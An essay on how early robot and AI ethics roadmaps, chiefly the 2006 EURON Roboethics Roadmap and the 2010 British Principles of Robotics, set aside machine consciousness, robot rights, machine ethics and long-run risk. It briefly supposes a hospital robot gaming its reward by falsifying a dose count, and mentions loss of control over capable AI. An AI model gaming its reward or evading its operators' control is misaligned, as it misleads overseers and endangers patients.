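# How scoping choices in early robot and AI ethics roadmaps shaped which problems were studied

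## What is a scoping choice, and how could one change what gets studied?

In 2006 a European network of robotics researchers produced the first roadmap for the study of robot ethics, the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, with contributions from more than 50 scientists and scholars. Its coordinator, Gianmarco Veruggio, wrote in it that they considered the problem of consciousness in robots "premature" and had only hinted at it.

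A scoping choice is a decision about which problems a research agenda will include and which it will leave out. The passage that records this decision, sometimes with reasons, is a scope statement. Between 2006 and 2019, research networks, funders and expert groups wrote the first agendas for the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). Several of these agendas set aside machine consciousness, the moral decisions of robots themselves, or long-run risk, meaning possible large-scale harm from AI much more capable than the AI of the day. The documents show these exclusions, but finding out whether they caused other people to neglect the problems is harder and requires evidence from grants, papers, careers and the recollections of those involved.

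### Who writes a roadmap, and for whom

A research roadmap is a plan in which people from a field set out where it should go over the next ten or twenty years and what stands in the way. The industrialist Robert Galvin, who urged scientists to adopt the practice, described a roadmap in *Science Roadmaps* (1998) as "an extended look at the future of a chosen field of inquiry" that draws on the knowledge and imagination of the field's leading people. This definition already involves a scoping choice, because somebody has to decide who the leading people are.

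Government agencies, research networks and professional societies commission most research roadmaps, and a roadmap's influence depends on what its sponsor controls. For the *Astrobiology Roadmap Workshop* (1998), NASA convened researchers for three days in July to plan the "nascent field" of astrobiology for the years 2000 to 2020. The participants were to define scientific goals, work out what missions and technology each goal required, and match those requirements to programmes already in NASA's strategic plans. Because NASA controlled those programmes, questions included in the roadmap could realistically get funding.

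EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, had less control over its field. It funded the ethics project in 2005 as a companion to a general roadmap for robotics over the next 20 years. Veruggio described the result as a preliminary release that was open to correction and was not a declaration of principles. He wanted parliaments, laboratories, ethics committees, industry and the press to help build later versions. But the July 2006 release was marked "restricted circulation", so its first readers were probably a smaller group than this.

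### The strands of research

A hospital robot that brings patients their medicine shows how the main strands differ. Roboethics, a name Veruggio coined in 2002, is the ethics of the people who design, make and use the robot. It covers, for example, what the manufacturer owes a patient whom the robot injures. Machine ethics is research on building moral rules or moral reasoning into the robot itself, so that it can decide, for example, whether to alert a doctor when a patient refuses a dose. *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) reports on a 2005 symposium where computer scientists and philosophers discussed how to reach the "ultimate goal of creating an ethical machine".

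Researchers on machine consciousness ask whether a robot could have experiences, or try to build one that does. Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, divided their work by the kind of machine studied: those that behave as conscious beings do, those that model mental features such as imagination or emotion, those with an architecture that some theory links to human consciousness, and those that really feel something. Gamez considered work on the fourth kind the most philosophically problematic. If a count of research output combined all four, many papers on computer models of emotion could hide a complete absence of work on machines that have emotions.

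AI ethics and AI safety deal with AI systems in general, whether or not they have a body. AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and the social harms of systems already in use, and they would ask whether the robot's software serves some groups of patients worse than others. AI safety researchers work on preventing accidents, loss of control and catastrophe from capable systems. They would ask whether a machine rewarded for each delivered dose might learn to falsify the count, and what a far more capable machine might do if it learned to cheat in the same way. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the two as communities that have developed in relative isolation.

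The documents at issue span thirteen years:

- 2006: *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, from the European Robotics Research Network.
- 2009: report of a panel on long-term AI futures, convened by the president of the AAAI, the main American AI society.
- 2010: *Principles of Robotics*, from a workshop of two British research councils.
- 2015: research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk.
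- 2016: *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, from a study panel at Stanford University.
- 2016: *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from the White House.
- 2019: *Ethically Aligned Design*, first edition, from the engineers' association IEEE.
- 2019: *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from an expert group of the European Commission.

Some of these documents are plans for research, and others are guidance for designers and governments. In guidance, a sentence about scope limits what designers have to consider and affects what researchers study only indirectly.

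### Boundary work and undone science

Boundary work is the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for the way researchers mark what counts as proper work in their field. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied scientists who attributed selected qualities to science to exclude a rival activity. In early 19th-century Edinburgh, for example, the phrenologist George Combe said anyone could check his claims, but the city's anatomists replied that only specialists could judge them. The anatomists succeeded in excluding phrenology from science.

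Gieryn expected professions to do boundary work when they want to expand into territory that others claim, keep authority and resources to themselves, or protect their independence. These boundaries affect who gets funding. In Gieryn's example, the US National Science Foundation adopts standards that ensure some physicists get money and no psychics do.

The historical cases all concern the border between science and something else. Gieryn remarked that the same rhetoric is "no doubt" used between specialties within science, but he did not study this. Applying the idea to a robotics roadmap is therefore an extension, and the fit is imperfect because calling a topic premature postpones it, which is milder than calling it unscientific. The term also does not imply deception. Gieryn insisted that nobody could accuse the scientists in these disputes of bad faith, since science does have the various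 qualities they chose to stress.

In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) used the term "undone science" for areas of research that are unfunded, incomplete or ignored even though social movements or other civil society groups consider them worth doing. A gap in the literature counts only if one of these groups wants it filled. In one of their cases, critics of the chemical industry around the Great Lakes wanted systematic research on substitutes for chlorinated chemicals. They argued that a century of momentum behind chlorine had steered the industry's research away from the alternatives.

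Frickel and colleagues attribute such gaps to elites setting the agendas of public and private funders, but they call this only a tendency, because funders differ, elites disagree, and some projects need no grant. The last exception matters a good deal in robot ethics, where much of the work on whether a machine could matter morally is philosophy and requires little more than the philosopher's time. Frickel and colleagues also point out that one group's undone science may be another's "negative knowledge", meaning knowledge that people consider dangerous or not worth pursuing.

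### Four routes from a sentence to a field

If a group of respected researchers writes that a topic is beyond the scope of their agenda, that statement could affect people outside the group through money, invitations, vocabulary or reputation.

Funding is the most direct way for a scoping choice to change what gets studied. A funder may copy a roadmap's scope into a call for proposals, which makes projects on the excluded topic ineligible, however good they are. This effect can be traced because public funders usually publish their calls and the projects they choose. It can only happen, though, if whoever wrote or sponsored the roadmap has some control over a budget, as NASA did.

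Roadmaps also bring people together, and those who meet over one agenda may go on to write the next. Veruggio says participants were chosen for their previous activity in the ethics of technology or robots, a cross-cultural attitude, and an interest in applied ethics. A philosopher of mind with no interest in applied questions would probably not have been chosen. During the workshop in Genoa, the chairs of an IEEE committee on roboethics held their own meeting, and participants heard about Ethicbots, a parallel European project. Such contacts could spread a choice of subject from one group to another. The selection of participants could equally have produced that choice in the first place, because people interested in applied ethics were unlikely to make consciousness a top priority.

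Veruggio wrote that naming things gives them reality, noted that "roboethics" recalls bioethics, and listed the kinds of institution and publication that had adopted the word. Later authors who search under an established name and cite what they find may inherit its limits. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, suggests that the early definitions of roboethics and machine ethics may explain why later writers often complained that scholars had paid little attention to whether machines deserve moral consideration. Harris does not test this suggestion and gives counter-examples: in 2005 and 2006, Steve Torrance, David Calverley and Peter Asaro all raised the rights or treatment of machines in venues where the two fields were taking shape. Perhaps the later writers had not found the existing work, since Harris also reports that researchers on this subject often seemed unaware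 of one another's publications.

Concern for reputation can change what researchers study without any formal rule or change in funding. In 2002 and 2003, Joanna Kempner, one of Frickel's co-authors, and colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about research they avoided as taboo or too contentious. Formal prohibitions explained some of this avoidance, but more often the researchers had learned an unwritten rule when they or a colleague came under attack for breaking it, and the episode became a "cautionary tale". Much of the pressure came from activists, such as opponents of animal experiments. Kempner chose the sample to show the range of such experiences, so it can't establish how common they are. Frickel and colleagues conclude from the interviews that a field's agenda can change even when its funding hardly does.

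Machine consciousness may have carried a similar stigma. According to the abstract of *Neural Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2008), the subject might have been "suppressed as an inappropriate pursuit" some years before, but had since become legitimate. If that is right, the stigma probably predated the 2006 roadmap and had lifted within about two years of it, the opposite of what we would expect if the roadmap had created the stigma.

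### Cause or record?

The rival explanation is that these agendas merely recorded what the writers' colleagues already thought. On that account, the same topics would have gone without money and attention even if nobody had written the scoping sentence.

Veruggio's text gives this some support. Veruggio credits D. Cerqui with the observation that roboticists had taken three positions since their first symposium on the subject in 2004. Some had no interest in ethics, some cared about short-term questions such as help for the elderly, and some had long-term concerns such as the digital divide between rich and poor countries. The long-term concerns mentioned do not include consciousness or catastrophe. Yet Veruggio also describes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that artificial agents can do good or evil and have good or evil done to them, and J. Storrs Hall's forecast of machines morally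 better than people. The contributors knew of more views than their agenda covered, so they did choose what to include. The two explanations may both be true, since a group can record a common opinion and also make it harder to dissent from by publishing it under a respected name.

Timing helps show whether a roadmap caused a topic's neglect, because a document cannot cause neglect that came before it. Harris recounts that Hall in 2000, and Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen in 2004, had already treated machine ethics as a matter of how machines behave and left aside how people should treat machines. This is evidence that the exclusion did not originate with the roadmap. Long-run questions were also discussed before 2006. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, a 2005 paper, was framed for a symposium on machine ethics.

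Comparing research output before and after a document appeared can show whether anything changed. Gamez lists ten meetings on machine consciousness, seven between 2001 and 2005 and then one a year from 2006 to 2008. The last was still to come when the review went online in June 2007. That sequence doesn't look like a collapse. Ten meetings is a small sample, though, and a fair comparison also requires a neighbouring topic that no agenda excluded, to account for growth in the field as a whole.

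In another field, *Aligning research agendas and evidence on violence against women and children* matched research abstracts to the questions on an agenda and sorted those that did not fit into new categories. Most research on decolonisation fell outside the agenda, yet work engaging with postcolonial theory seemed to be expanding. This method measures how well an agenda and a literature fit, but it cannot show which shaped the other.

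Insiders can supply details that no count can, such as who asked to drop a topic, what the alternatives were, and whether an applicant rewrote a proposal after reading an agenda. But memory is selective, and a person whose subject lost out has a motive to blame the document. A letter or draft from the time is better evidence than an interview ten years later.

Citations show at least that later authors knew of a work. Harris searched 270 publications on the moral consideration of machines and found Veruggio's name in 21, "roboethics" in 38 and "machine ethics" in 70, without checking each hit by hand. Some people working on the excluded subject therefore knew of Veruggio. They studied it anyway, and anyone who gave it up would have left no paper to search. The most informative citation would be one where a later committee or funder cites an earlier agenda as its reason for leaving out the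 same problem.

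## What did the 2006 European roboethics roadmap leave out, and why?

The EURON roadmap sets aside the questions of whether robots might become conscious and deserve rights, and how robots themselves should make moral decisions. The 42-page document, presented as a first release, explains both choices on one page. It also does not cover long-run risk, although it never explicitly excludes the topic.

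### From Sanremo to Genoa

In January 2004, roboticists met with philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists for two days in Sanremo, Italy, at the First International Symposium on Roboethics. *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) names three organisers: Scuola di Robotica, a nonprofit association in Genoa that Veruggio led; a laboratory at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa; and a theological institute in Rome.

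The possible danger of robots to humanity was part of the debate from the start. Veruggio's account opens with two warnings. Joseph Rotblat, a nuclear physicist and Nobel laureate, had spoken against intelligent robots that could replicate themselves without control. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had written in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Veruggio called such questions plausible and justified, if sometimes overdramatic, and moved on to what robots were already doing, including killing people as "intelligent" weapons.

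EURON was part of the European Commission's research programme for 2003 to 2007. In 2005 it funded a workshop, or "atelier", that Scuola di Robotica had proposed together with Sant'Anna and LAAS, a French national laboratory. Veruggio expected to hold it in Rome that October, but it took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006.

In April 2005 he outlined what the debate should analyse: jobs, dependence on robots, health care, unequal access, war and terrorism, and legal responsibility for what robots do. The outline did not include consciousness, robot rights or self-replicating machines. Most of the scope was therefore set ten months before the contributors met.

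The organisers also settled the project's frame, at least in outline, before they chose the participants. According to Veruggio, they discussed the profile of the project, then selected people, then worked out the programme with them by e-mail. Each participant prepared a major contribution in their own area and shorter ones on other topics. The choice of participants therefore did not determine the initial frame, though the organisers chose people who were likely to be comfortable with it. The roadmap does not record whether anyone in Genoa argued for a wider frame.

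The roadmap had 50 or more contributors. In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a conference paper from December 2006, Veruggio also mentions more than 50 other specialists from Europe, the United States and Japan who had not attended the workshop but had offered to comment on the text. He does not say how many people in either group discussed the scope statement, so neither figure shows how many supported it.

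### A ten-year window

In the first part of the scope statement, "Near Future Urgency", the contributors considered a period of ten years, within which they thought they could infer certain developments from the state of robotics at the time. They therefore considered it premature to deal with the "possible emergence of human functions in the robot", such as consciousness, free will, self-consciousness, a sense of dignity and emotions. As a result, they did not examine whether people should avoid treating robots as slaves, or whether robots should have the respect, rights and dignity that we owe to human workers.

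The argument depends on a forecast that none of these functions would emerge by about 2016. The contributors did not state that forecast outright or offer evidence for it, although few roboticists at the time would have asked for any. They also did not explain why the ethics covered only ten years, half of the 20 for which EURON's engineers were planning.

The step from consciousness to rights is more open to dispute, because it assumes that how we treat a robot matters morally only if the robot has something like a human mind. The roadmap later describes Floridi's "mind-less morality", under which artificial agents can be moral patients (beings that others can treat well or badly) without anyone having to settle whether they have mental states. If Floridi is right, a forecast about consciousness cannot settle whether robots matter morally. The contributors included this view but did not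 answer it. In their defence, the literature they had in mind compared robots with slaves and human workers, and those comparisons are much weaker if robots have no inner life.

Veruggio wrote that the contributors had "only hinted at" the premature topics. The chapter on humanoids, for example, begins with the ambition of building a robot that could match or even surpass human intelligence. It also warns that humanoids could become an extraordinary tool for controlling people "well before evolving to become conscious agents". The warning treats conscious robots as a real possibility, but it also gives a reason to study people's misuse of robots first, since that would come sooner.

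The roadmap's contributors did not ask what a robot might feel, but they did ask whether it is right for a robot to express emotion. They also listed attachment, panic and confusion between the real and the artificial among the psychological problems that humanoids could cause. The agenda therefore included research on a lonely patient's affection for a robot, but not on whether the robot could suffer.

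### Human ethics before artificial ethics

The second part of the scope statement limits the roadmap to "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users" and excludes the robot's own "artificial ethics". The contributors said they knew of papers on giving moral values to robots' decisions, and on whether robots might one day be moral entities like human beings or even more so, but they had chosen to examine the people involved instead.

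The roadmap gives three reasons for this choice. The first is the ten-year window, since the choice was made "for the same reasons" as the previous one. The second is that terrorism, implants, human augmentation and the use of military robots against populations without such technology were urgent and serious enough to need their own investigation. The third is that unless roboethics first took root in society, the premises for putting an artificial ethics into robots' control systems would be missing. This seems to mean that people have to agree on what robots should do before engineers can write it into software.

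The ten-year window is the weakest of these reasons. A robot does not need to be conscious to follow a moral rule, and researchers had been working on such rules for years. The roadmap's reference list includes Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992), James Gips's *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1995) and a 2002 work by Wendell Wallach on creating an artificial moral agent. Urgency and sequence are better reasons for leaving robots' own decisions out of a first release, and neither implies that work on those decisions was a mistake.

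The two kinds of ethics are also hard to separate. If a designer decides that a hospital robot must alert a doctor whenever a patient refuses a dose, that decision belongs to the designer's ethics, and once it is in the software it is also part of the robot's artificial ethics. The contributors noticed this difficulty and, in a list of open questions, asked how far engineers can go in embodying ethics in a robot, which kind of ethics would be correct, and whether it would conflict with the robot's autonomy. They also asked whether roboethics is the ethics of robots or of robotics scientists, although they had already answered that in the scope statement 17 pages earlier.

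The roadmap's structure narrowed its coverage further. Most of the ethical analysis follows a classification of robots that the contributors took, with few changes, from EURON's general roadmap. It has eight areas:

- humanoids
- industrial production
- household robots and intelligent homes
- networked robots
- outdoor robots
- health care
- military robots
- education and entertainment

Veruggio wrote that in every area he and his colleagues had tried to analyse "the current situation rather than the imaginable", and had put applied ethics ahead of theory. Dividing the subject into eight product areas is a convenient way to find practical problems, but whether a machine's interests could ever count morally is a question about all of them, so it does not fit under any one.

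### What stayed in

These exclusions are narrower than a quick reading suggests. Robots' behaviour, including behaviour that nobody intended, is one of the roadmap's main subjects.

The section on the "artificial mind" explains how such behaviour could arise. A robot has to learn about its surroundings and the living beings in them, and it has to learn by trial and error from the effects of its own actions. This gives it a degree of autonomy, so it may sometimes act in ways its designers can't predict. Veruggio added that none of this requires robots to have consciousness, free will and emotions, as they do in science fiction. The contributors used "autonomy" in the engineering sense of operational autonomy, which is the ability to act without moment-to-moment human direction.

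Unpredictable behaviour appears as a problem in four of the eight areas: humanoids, household robots, networked teams of robots and military robots. For humanoids, the contributors recommended that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy whenever its correct behaviour "is not guaranteed". They also wanted a recorder like an aircraft's black box, serial numbers, encryption of personal data, and hardware or software keys to prevent illegal use. Today AI safety researchers work on similar problems of control and monitoring, though usually for software without a body. The resemblance is limited because the contributors considered robots that make errors and robots that criminals take over, but not a robot capable enough to prevent its operators from limiting it.

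The roadmap's chapter on military robots fills little more than a page. It covers autonomous tanks, intelligent missiles, pilotless bombers, robot soldiers, and exoskeletons for human soldiers. The problems it lists include robots' inability to cope with a complex and hostile scene and the difficulty of deciding who is liable for crimes. The contributors recommended public debate, critical thinking among the scientists involved, and working groups on compliance with international rules, but they did not propose a ban.

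One benefit listed in that chapter is that robots' unemotional behaviour could be "potentially more ethical than humans". Testing that claim would require studying how a robot soldier makes decisions, a subject the scope statement had set aside.

### Another meaning of "long-term"

The roadmap contains no statement about whether long-run risk was in scope. According to the introduction, the public was already asking whether robots could be dangerous for humankind, but the chapters that follow do not answer this question. Presumably the ten-year window excluded any harm that would require much more capable machines, though the contributors never said so.

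The roadmap has a passage on "long-term ethical concerns", where the term covers global and structural problems such as the digital divide. The phrase could mislead a reader today, because it had little to do with extinction or superhuman machines. The passage comes from an account by the anthropologist Cerqui of the positions roboticists took at Sanremo. Those with long-term concerns wondered whether rich countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor ones. Cerqui contrasted them with colleagues who asked only whether a robot's conduct was good or bad by the values of the time.

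The contributors must have known about the other kind of concern. Their reference list includes Joy's article, twice, along with Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a 1998 paper by Hans Moravec on when computer hardware would match the human brain, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A reference list is weak evidence that anyone discussed the works on it, but Veruggio's 2005 paper is stronger evidence because he quoted both Joy and Rotblat there. In the roadmap, Joy's article appears only in the reference list, and Rotblat is mentioned only in connection with Pugwash, the scientists' movement that grew out of fear of nuclear weapons.

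The roadmap does mention some large-scale harms. Among the problems with outdoor robots, the contributors listed excessive exploitation of the planet and a threat to all other forms of life on it. In the military chapter, they asked scientists to watch for "potential threats to humankind". In both places, the danger comes from what people might do with robots rather than from machines that pursue aims of their own.

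### Veruggio and Operto's later reasons

Veruggio repeated the scope statement in his conference paper of December 2006. That same month, he and Fiorella Operto, his colleague at Scuola di Robotica, repeated it almost word for word in *Roboethics*, an article for the *International Review of Information Ethics* (Veruggio and Operto 2006). The next steps in the conference paper were wider discussion of the text, better information for engineers, and promotion of a Japanese declaration on the peaceful coexistence of people and robots, none of which would have brought the excluded topics back.

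Veruggio still described the field as unsettled at about this time. In *Model behaviour*, an article for *The Engineer*, he commented on a report that the South Korean government was drawing up an ethical charter for robots. He objected that a charter should contain answers, whereas roboethics was still identifying "the real questions".

In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, an interview from about five years after Sanremo, Veruggio and Operto gave a fuller explanation. They discussed the ten-year window again, but Veruggio now called the emergence of human functions in robots "purely hypothetic", whereas in 2006 it had been "possible". He also argued on moral grounds that before discussing the rights of robots, "we have to ensure human rights to all the human beings on earth".

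This reason is different in kind from the ten-year window, which expires and which a better forecast could shorten or lengthen. A rule that human rights must come first would postpone the subject until everyone on earth enjoys them, whatever happened in robotics.

Veruggio also thought that much of the discussion rested on a confusion about words. He described a "Pinocchio principle", the belief that a robot that reproduces human functions more and more perfectly will eventually become human. He considered this a fallacy, because human nature also comes from growing up in a body and among other people. To mark the difference, he proposed writing "intelligence" for humans and "intelligence*" for robots. On his account, a machine that displays an emotion is using emotional language to interact with people, and only the people feel anything. If that is right, "premature" was the wrong word in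 2006, because a question that rests on a confusion does not become timely later. Veruggio did qualify his view, saying that a robot can't feel emotion "at least, not in the way we do it".

The interview also shows a motive more closely tied to the standing of robotics. Veruggio said he had found it hard to listen to discussions of robot rights and of robots as a superior species. He complained that roboticists themselves often spread such legends, out of narcissism or because it was fashionable to be a philosopher. He compared his colleagues' task to that of the 18th-century scientists who removed magic from electromagnetism. He thought the legends could frighten societies into obstructing research on advanced robots. He wanted the robotics community to become "the author of its own destiny" and to define the ethical side of its own work, with help from philosophers and lawyers.

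This closely fits Gieryn's idea of boundary work, because Veruggio was separating serious robotics from fantasy partly to protect researchers' freedom. That motive does not make his other reasons insincere. It is harder to judge how far it shaped the roadmap, because an interview given years later is poor evidence of what people thought in 2005. The roadmap does show a concern about outside scrutiny. It warns in its introduction that the public and governments could soon scrutinize robotics as they had nuclear physics and bioengineering, and it aimed to open a debate before some grievous event forced one. The irritation with talk of robot rights is on record only later.

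The focus on human ethics had been a decision for "this 1.0 release" in 2006, but by the time of the interview it had also become part of how Veruggio defined roboethics. He said that roboethics was not the "Ethics of Robots", nor an ethical chip in the hardware, nor ethical behaviour in the software. He assigned the technical side to another school, which he called "Robot-Ethics" and described as the study of safety procedures to be built into robots. People who came to the field through his definition would have had no reason to expect a later release to cover what the first had postponed.

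He did discuss one kind of robot decision at length, the decision to kill. He argued that only humans can bear moral responsibility and that only they should decide whether other humans live or die. He considered giving robots a "license to kill" too grave a step for any single nation and said it required international debate. Even here, he focused on what people may authorise and left aside how a robot might decide well.

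### Asaro's case for a wider agenda

The *International Review of Information Ethics* published Veruggio and Operto's article in a 2006 special issue, *Ethics in Robotics*, alongside papers that took up what the roadmap had left out. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) argued that a robot can be a real moral agent in certain circumstances without being a person. He required, among other things, that the robot be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, and that its behaviour make sense only if we ascribe to it some intention to do good or harm.

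In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) distinguished three subjects that "ethics in robotics" can cover: how a robot itself chooses between right and wrong, how its designers and users should behave, and how people should treat it. EURON's contributors had chosen the second. Asaro argued for covering all three together because he thought they were aspects of one problem, which is how to distribute moral responsibility in a system of people and machines.

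His main argument was that moral agency comes in degrees. We already accept this for children, who can't sign contracts and are not fully responsible for what they do. Asaro described a similar series for robots:

1. A robot has moral significance when its choices have serious consequences, even if it chooses in a way no more moral than rolling dice.
2. It has moral intelligence when its designers have given it some ability to reason about values or principles.
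3. It has dynamic moral intelligence when it can learn new ethical lessons or develop its own ethical system.
4. It is a full moral agent only if it has further qualities, which might include consciousness, self-awareness, or the ability to feel pain or fear death.

Asaro thought that the third stage was already possible in a rudimentary form in 2006. If so, the contributors had grouped together capabilities with very different timetables. It might well have been too early to address full moral agency, but robots at the earlier stages were already a current concern, and their designers had to choose which ethical system to give them. An agenda for designers' ethics that excludes this choice omits one of the main ethical decisions designers make.

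His priorities were close to Veruggio's. He wrote that a robot ethic should first prevent robots from doing harm and only secondarily resolve their uncertain moral status. He expected truly autonomous moral agents to remain a theoretical and technical challenge for the foreseeable future. He also warned against treating robots as moral agents too early, because people could then avoid responsibility for what they did through the robots. To assign responsibility in the meantime, he recommended borrowing from the law, which already holds corporations liable without first deciding whether they are moral beings.

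The disagreement is therefore about whether a field can safely postpone some of its questions. EURON's contributors thought it could deal with human conduct first. Asaro expected robots to move gradually into morally significant jobs, with no clear moment at which the postponed questions would have to be answered. He even considered that robots might one day demand rights they did not deserve under human theories, and might reject our reasons for refusing. A framework that covered only designers and users would help little in that situation. Asaro's own paper did not resolve these questions either, because he said he had space only to state the problems and not to offer substantial solutions.

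### The roadmap of 2025

In September 2023, researchers in robotics, computer science, social science and philosophy met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to plan the field again. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025), which has 31 authors, presents the result. It mentions the EURON roadmap as an early step in the field's history. It sorts unsolved problems by urgency, without a ten-year window, and names the people who should work on many of them.

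| Topic | EURON roadmap, 2006 | Dagstuhl roadmap, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot consciousness | Premature | No item |
| Robot rights | Not examined | No item |
| Robots as moral agents | Set aside for the first release | A question deserving more attention |
| Values in robots' own planning | Set aside for the first release | A medium-term task for computer scientists |
| Loss of control over very capable AI | No discussion | Mentioned under safety, with no task attached |

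The exclusion of robots' own decisions has largely ended. Araiza-Illan and colleagues still say that responsible robotics is about human responsibility, not about attributing responsibility to machines. But they want researchers to work out how a robot can plan when several values interact, and they ask philosophers, engineers and regulators to clarify how a robot's agency relates to causal, legal and moral responsibility. They place autonomous robots in a grey area between human agents and mere tools, much as Asaro did. They also call for new language to describe that area instead of terms borrowed from human psychology, an aim close to that of Veruggio's star.

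Long-run risk receives less attention. The authors explain that people in AI research and policy worry about artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that match or exceed humans in some abilities. They name misaligned values and loss of control among the dangers. They see a common foundation with robot safety, since both kinds of system have to act predictably and in line with human values. However, none of the research gaps they list is about this risk.

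Consciousness and rights are still excluded almost 20 years later, but the exclusion is now less visible because the 2025 paper does not state it. The 2006 roadmap told readers that it was leaving these subjects out and explained why. The 2025 paper counts animals among those whose interests matter and notes that most societies limit what people may do to sentient animals, but it does not discuss whether a robot could ever belong in that group.

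Araiza-Illan and colleagues' references do not support the conclusion that they inherited this gap from the EURON roadmap, which they cite only as history. When they say that responsibility belongs to humans, they cite a 2023 declaration on responsible AI by the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

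## Who decided what official ethics guidance would exclude?

The EURON roadmap had no authority over other researchers, but some later guidance had official sponsors. In 2010 two British research councils hosted the workshop that drafted the *Principles of Robotics*, and in 2018 the European Commission appointed an expert group to write ethics guidelines for AI. According to later accounts by people involved in each, governments and companies shaped parts of both documents, but academics did much to keep out questions about what a machine might be or what it might be owed.

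### Rules for robotics, not for robots

In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, which fund university research in Britain, held a retreat for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The participants drafted five principles, which went online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprinted them with the original commentary. In shortened form, they are:

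1. Robots are "multi-use tools". Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security.
2. "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." Designers and operators should comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable.
3. "Robots are products." Designers should use processes that assure their safety and security.
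4. Robots are "manufactured artefacts". Designers should not exploit vulnerable users by deceiving them, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out which person is legally responsible for any robot.

The participants began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. They thought the laws unworkable because a robot can't know every way a human might come to harm. But their main objection was that Asimov's laws address robots "as if they were people", when real laws have to address the humans who design and use robots.

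EURON's contributors had also put human conduct first, but they called the question of robot consciousness premature, which left it open for later study. The British group made no provision for returning to it and wrote that robots are "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools".

The second principle rules out robots as moral agents, meaning beings that can act rightly or wrongly and may be held responsible. The commentary extends this to robots that learn and to behaviour that designers did not foresee. If a robot breaks the law, one or more humans are always legally and morally responsible, so greater autonomy or intelligence would not make a robot a responsible agent.

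The third principle has a similar but less direct effect on robots as moral patients. "Robots are simply not people," the authors wrote, and they compared an owner's wish to protect a robot with the use of alarms for houses and cars. On this view, protecting a robot serves its owner, and the robot has no claim of its own. The authors also considered how to register robots. In Britain at the time, cars had to have a registered keeper, but dog and cat owners did not have to register. The authors preferred the car model because people might need to stop a dangerous robot or seek compensation for damage. That reason is practical, but pets would have been an example of property whose suffering matters morally.

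The fourth principle treated emotion as a matter of consumer protection. Its drafters worried that once an owner had become attached to a robot toy, the manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs or desires and charge the family for meeting them. They proposed guaranteeing users a way to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and see what the robot really was. They found this principle the hardest to express and spent a great deal of time on the wording. Like the EURON roadmap, it covered people's feelings for robots but not any feelings the robots might have.

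### Bryson's account of the retreat

*The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) is a participant's account of the drafting. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, presented the paper at a workshop for the principles' fifth anniversary. She recalled that the research councils had given little guidance and had not asked for a document. The academics wanted something to show for their time, so on the last day everyone present spent many hours writing one.

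The officials feared that the British public might reject robotics as it had rejected genetically modified food, and they told the participants that this would severely threaten the economy. Bryson wrote that the government also had "very specific concerns" about people who had been promoting fear of robots in the media, and that it wanted to shift attention towards safety.

The 2011 text supports this part of her account. Alongside the principles, the group issued seven messages for robotics researchers and companies. In one, they warned that irresponsible colleagues could put roboticists in the position of scientists working on genetic modification, whose statements to the press no longer had any effect. In another, they promised to contact journalists who published inaccurate stories.

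According to Bryson, however, the participants raised the points about responsibility and deception. The academics agreed to a striking degree that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma and people's eagerness to see themselves in machines. All of them had seen the confusion this caused, and they feared that companies and governments could exploit it by presenting robots as responsible for human lives, or even as substitutes for them. The officials knew that this position would anger some of the outstanding researchers they funded, and the participants expected it to anger some of their colleagues. If Bryson is right, the funders accepted this exclusion despite the anger they expected, rather than imposing it.

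Bryson wrote that most of those present had pacifist wishes and would have liked the first principle to rule out robots as tools for killing. But armies were already using robots as weapons, and the group was persuaded that opening with a principle everyone knew to be false would reduce its influence, so it made an exception for national security.

Bryson was recalling events from more than five years earlier, and she was not neutral, having published a chapter called *Robots should be slaves* in 2010. She later said that others who had helped write the principles agreed with her reconstruction when she checked it with them. She also said that many participants saw the retreat as a chance to become better known to their main funder. That could have made them reluctant to disagree with the officials, but it does not explain why they would press a point that the officials expected to cause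 trouble.

Her own reason for treating robots as products is moral. Companies build robots and people own them, and owning a person is wrong. She concluded that nobody should manufacture a robot that is a person, psychologically or morally. She accepted that a robot that suffers might be possible, but thought building one would be as unethical as putting faulty brakes on a car. In her view, the principles are advice about good practice and do not settle what is possible.

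This defence is stronger than anything in the 2011 commentary because it takes the possible suffering of machines seriously and tries to prevent it. But Bryson acknowledged that the principles themselves "do not go to this extreme of futurism". Someone who read only the official text would learn that robots are products, but not that there is a moral argument for keeping them that way.

### Are robots just tools?

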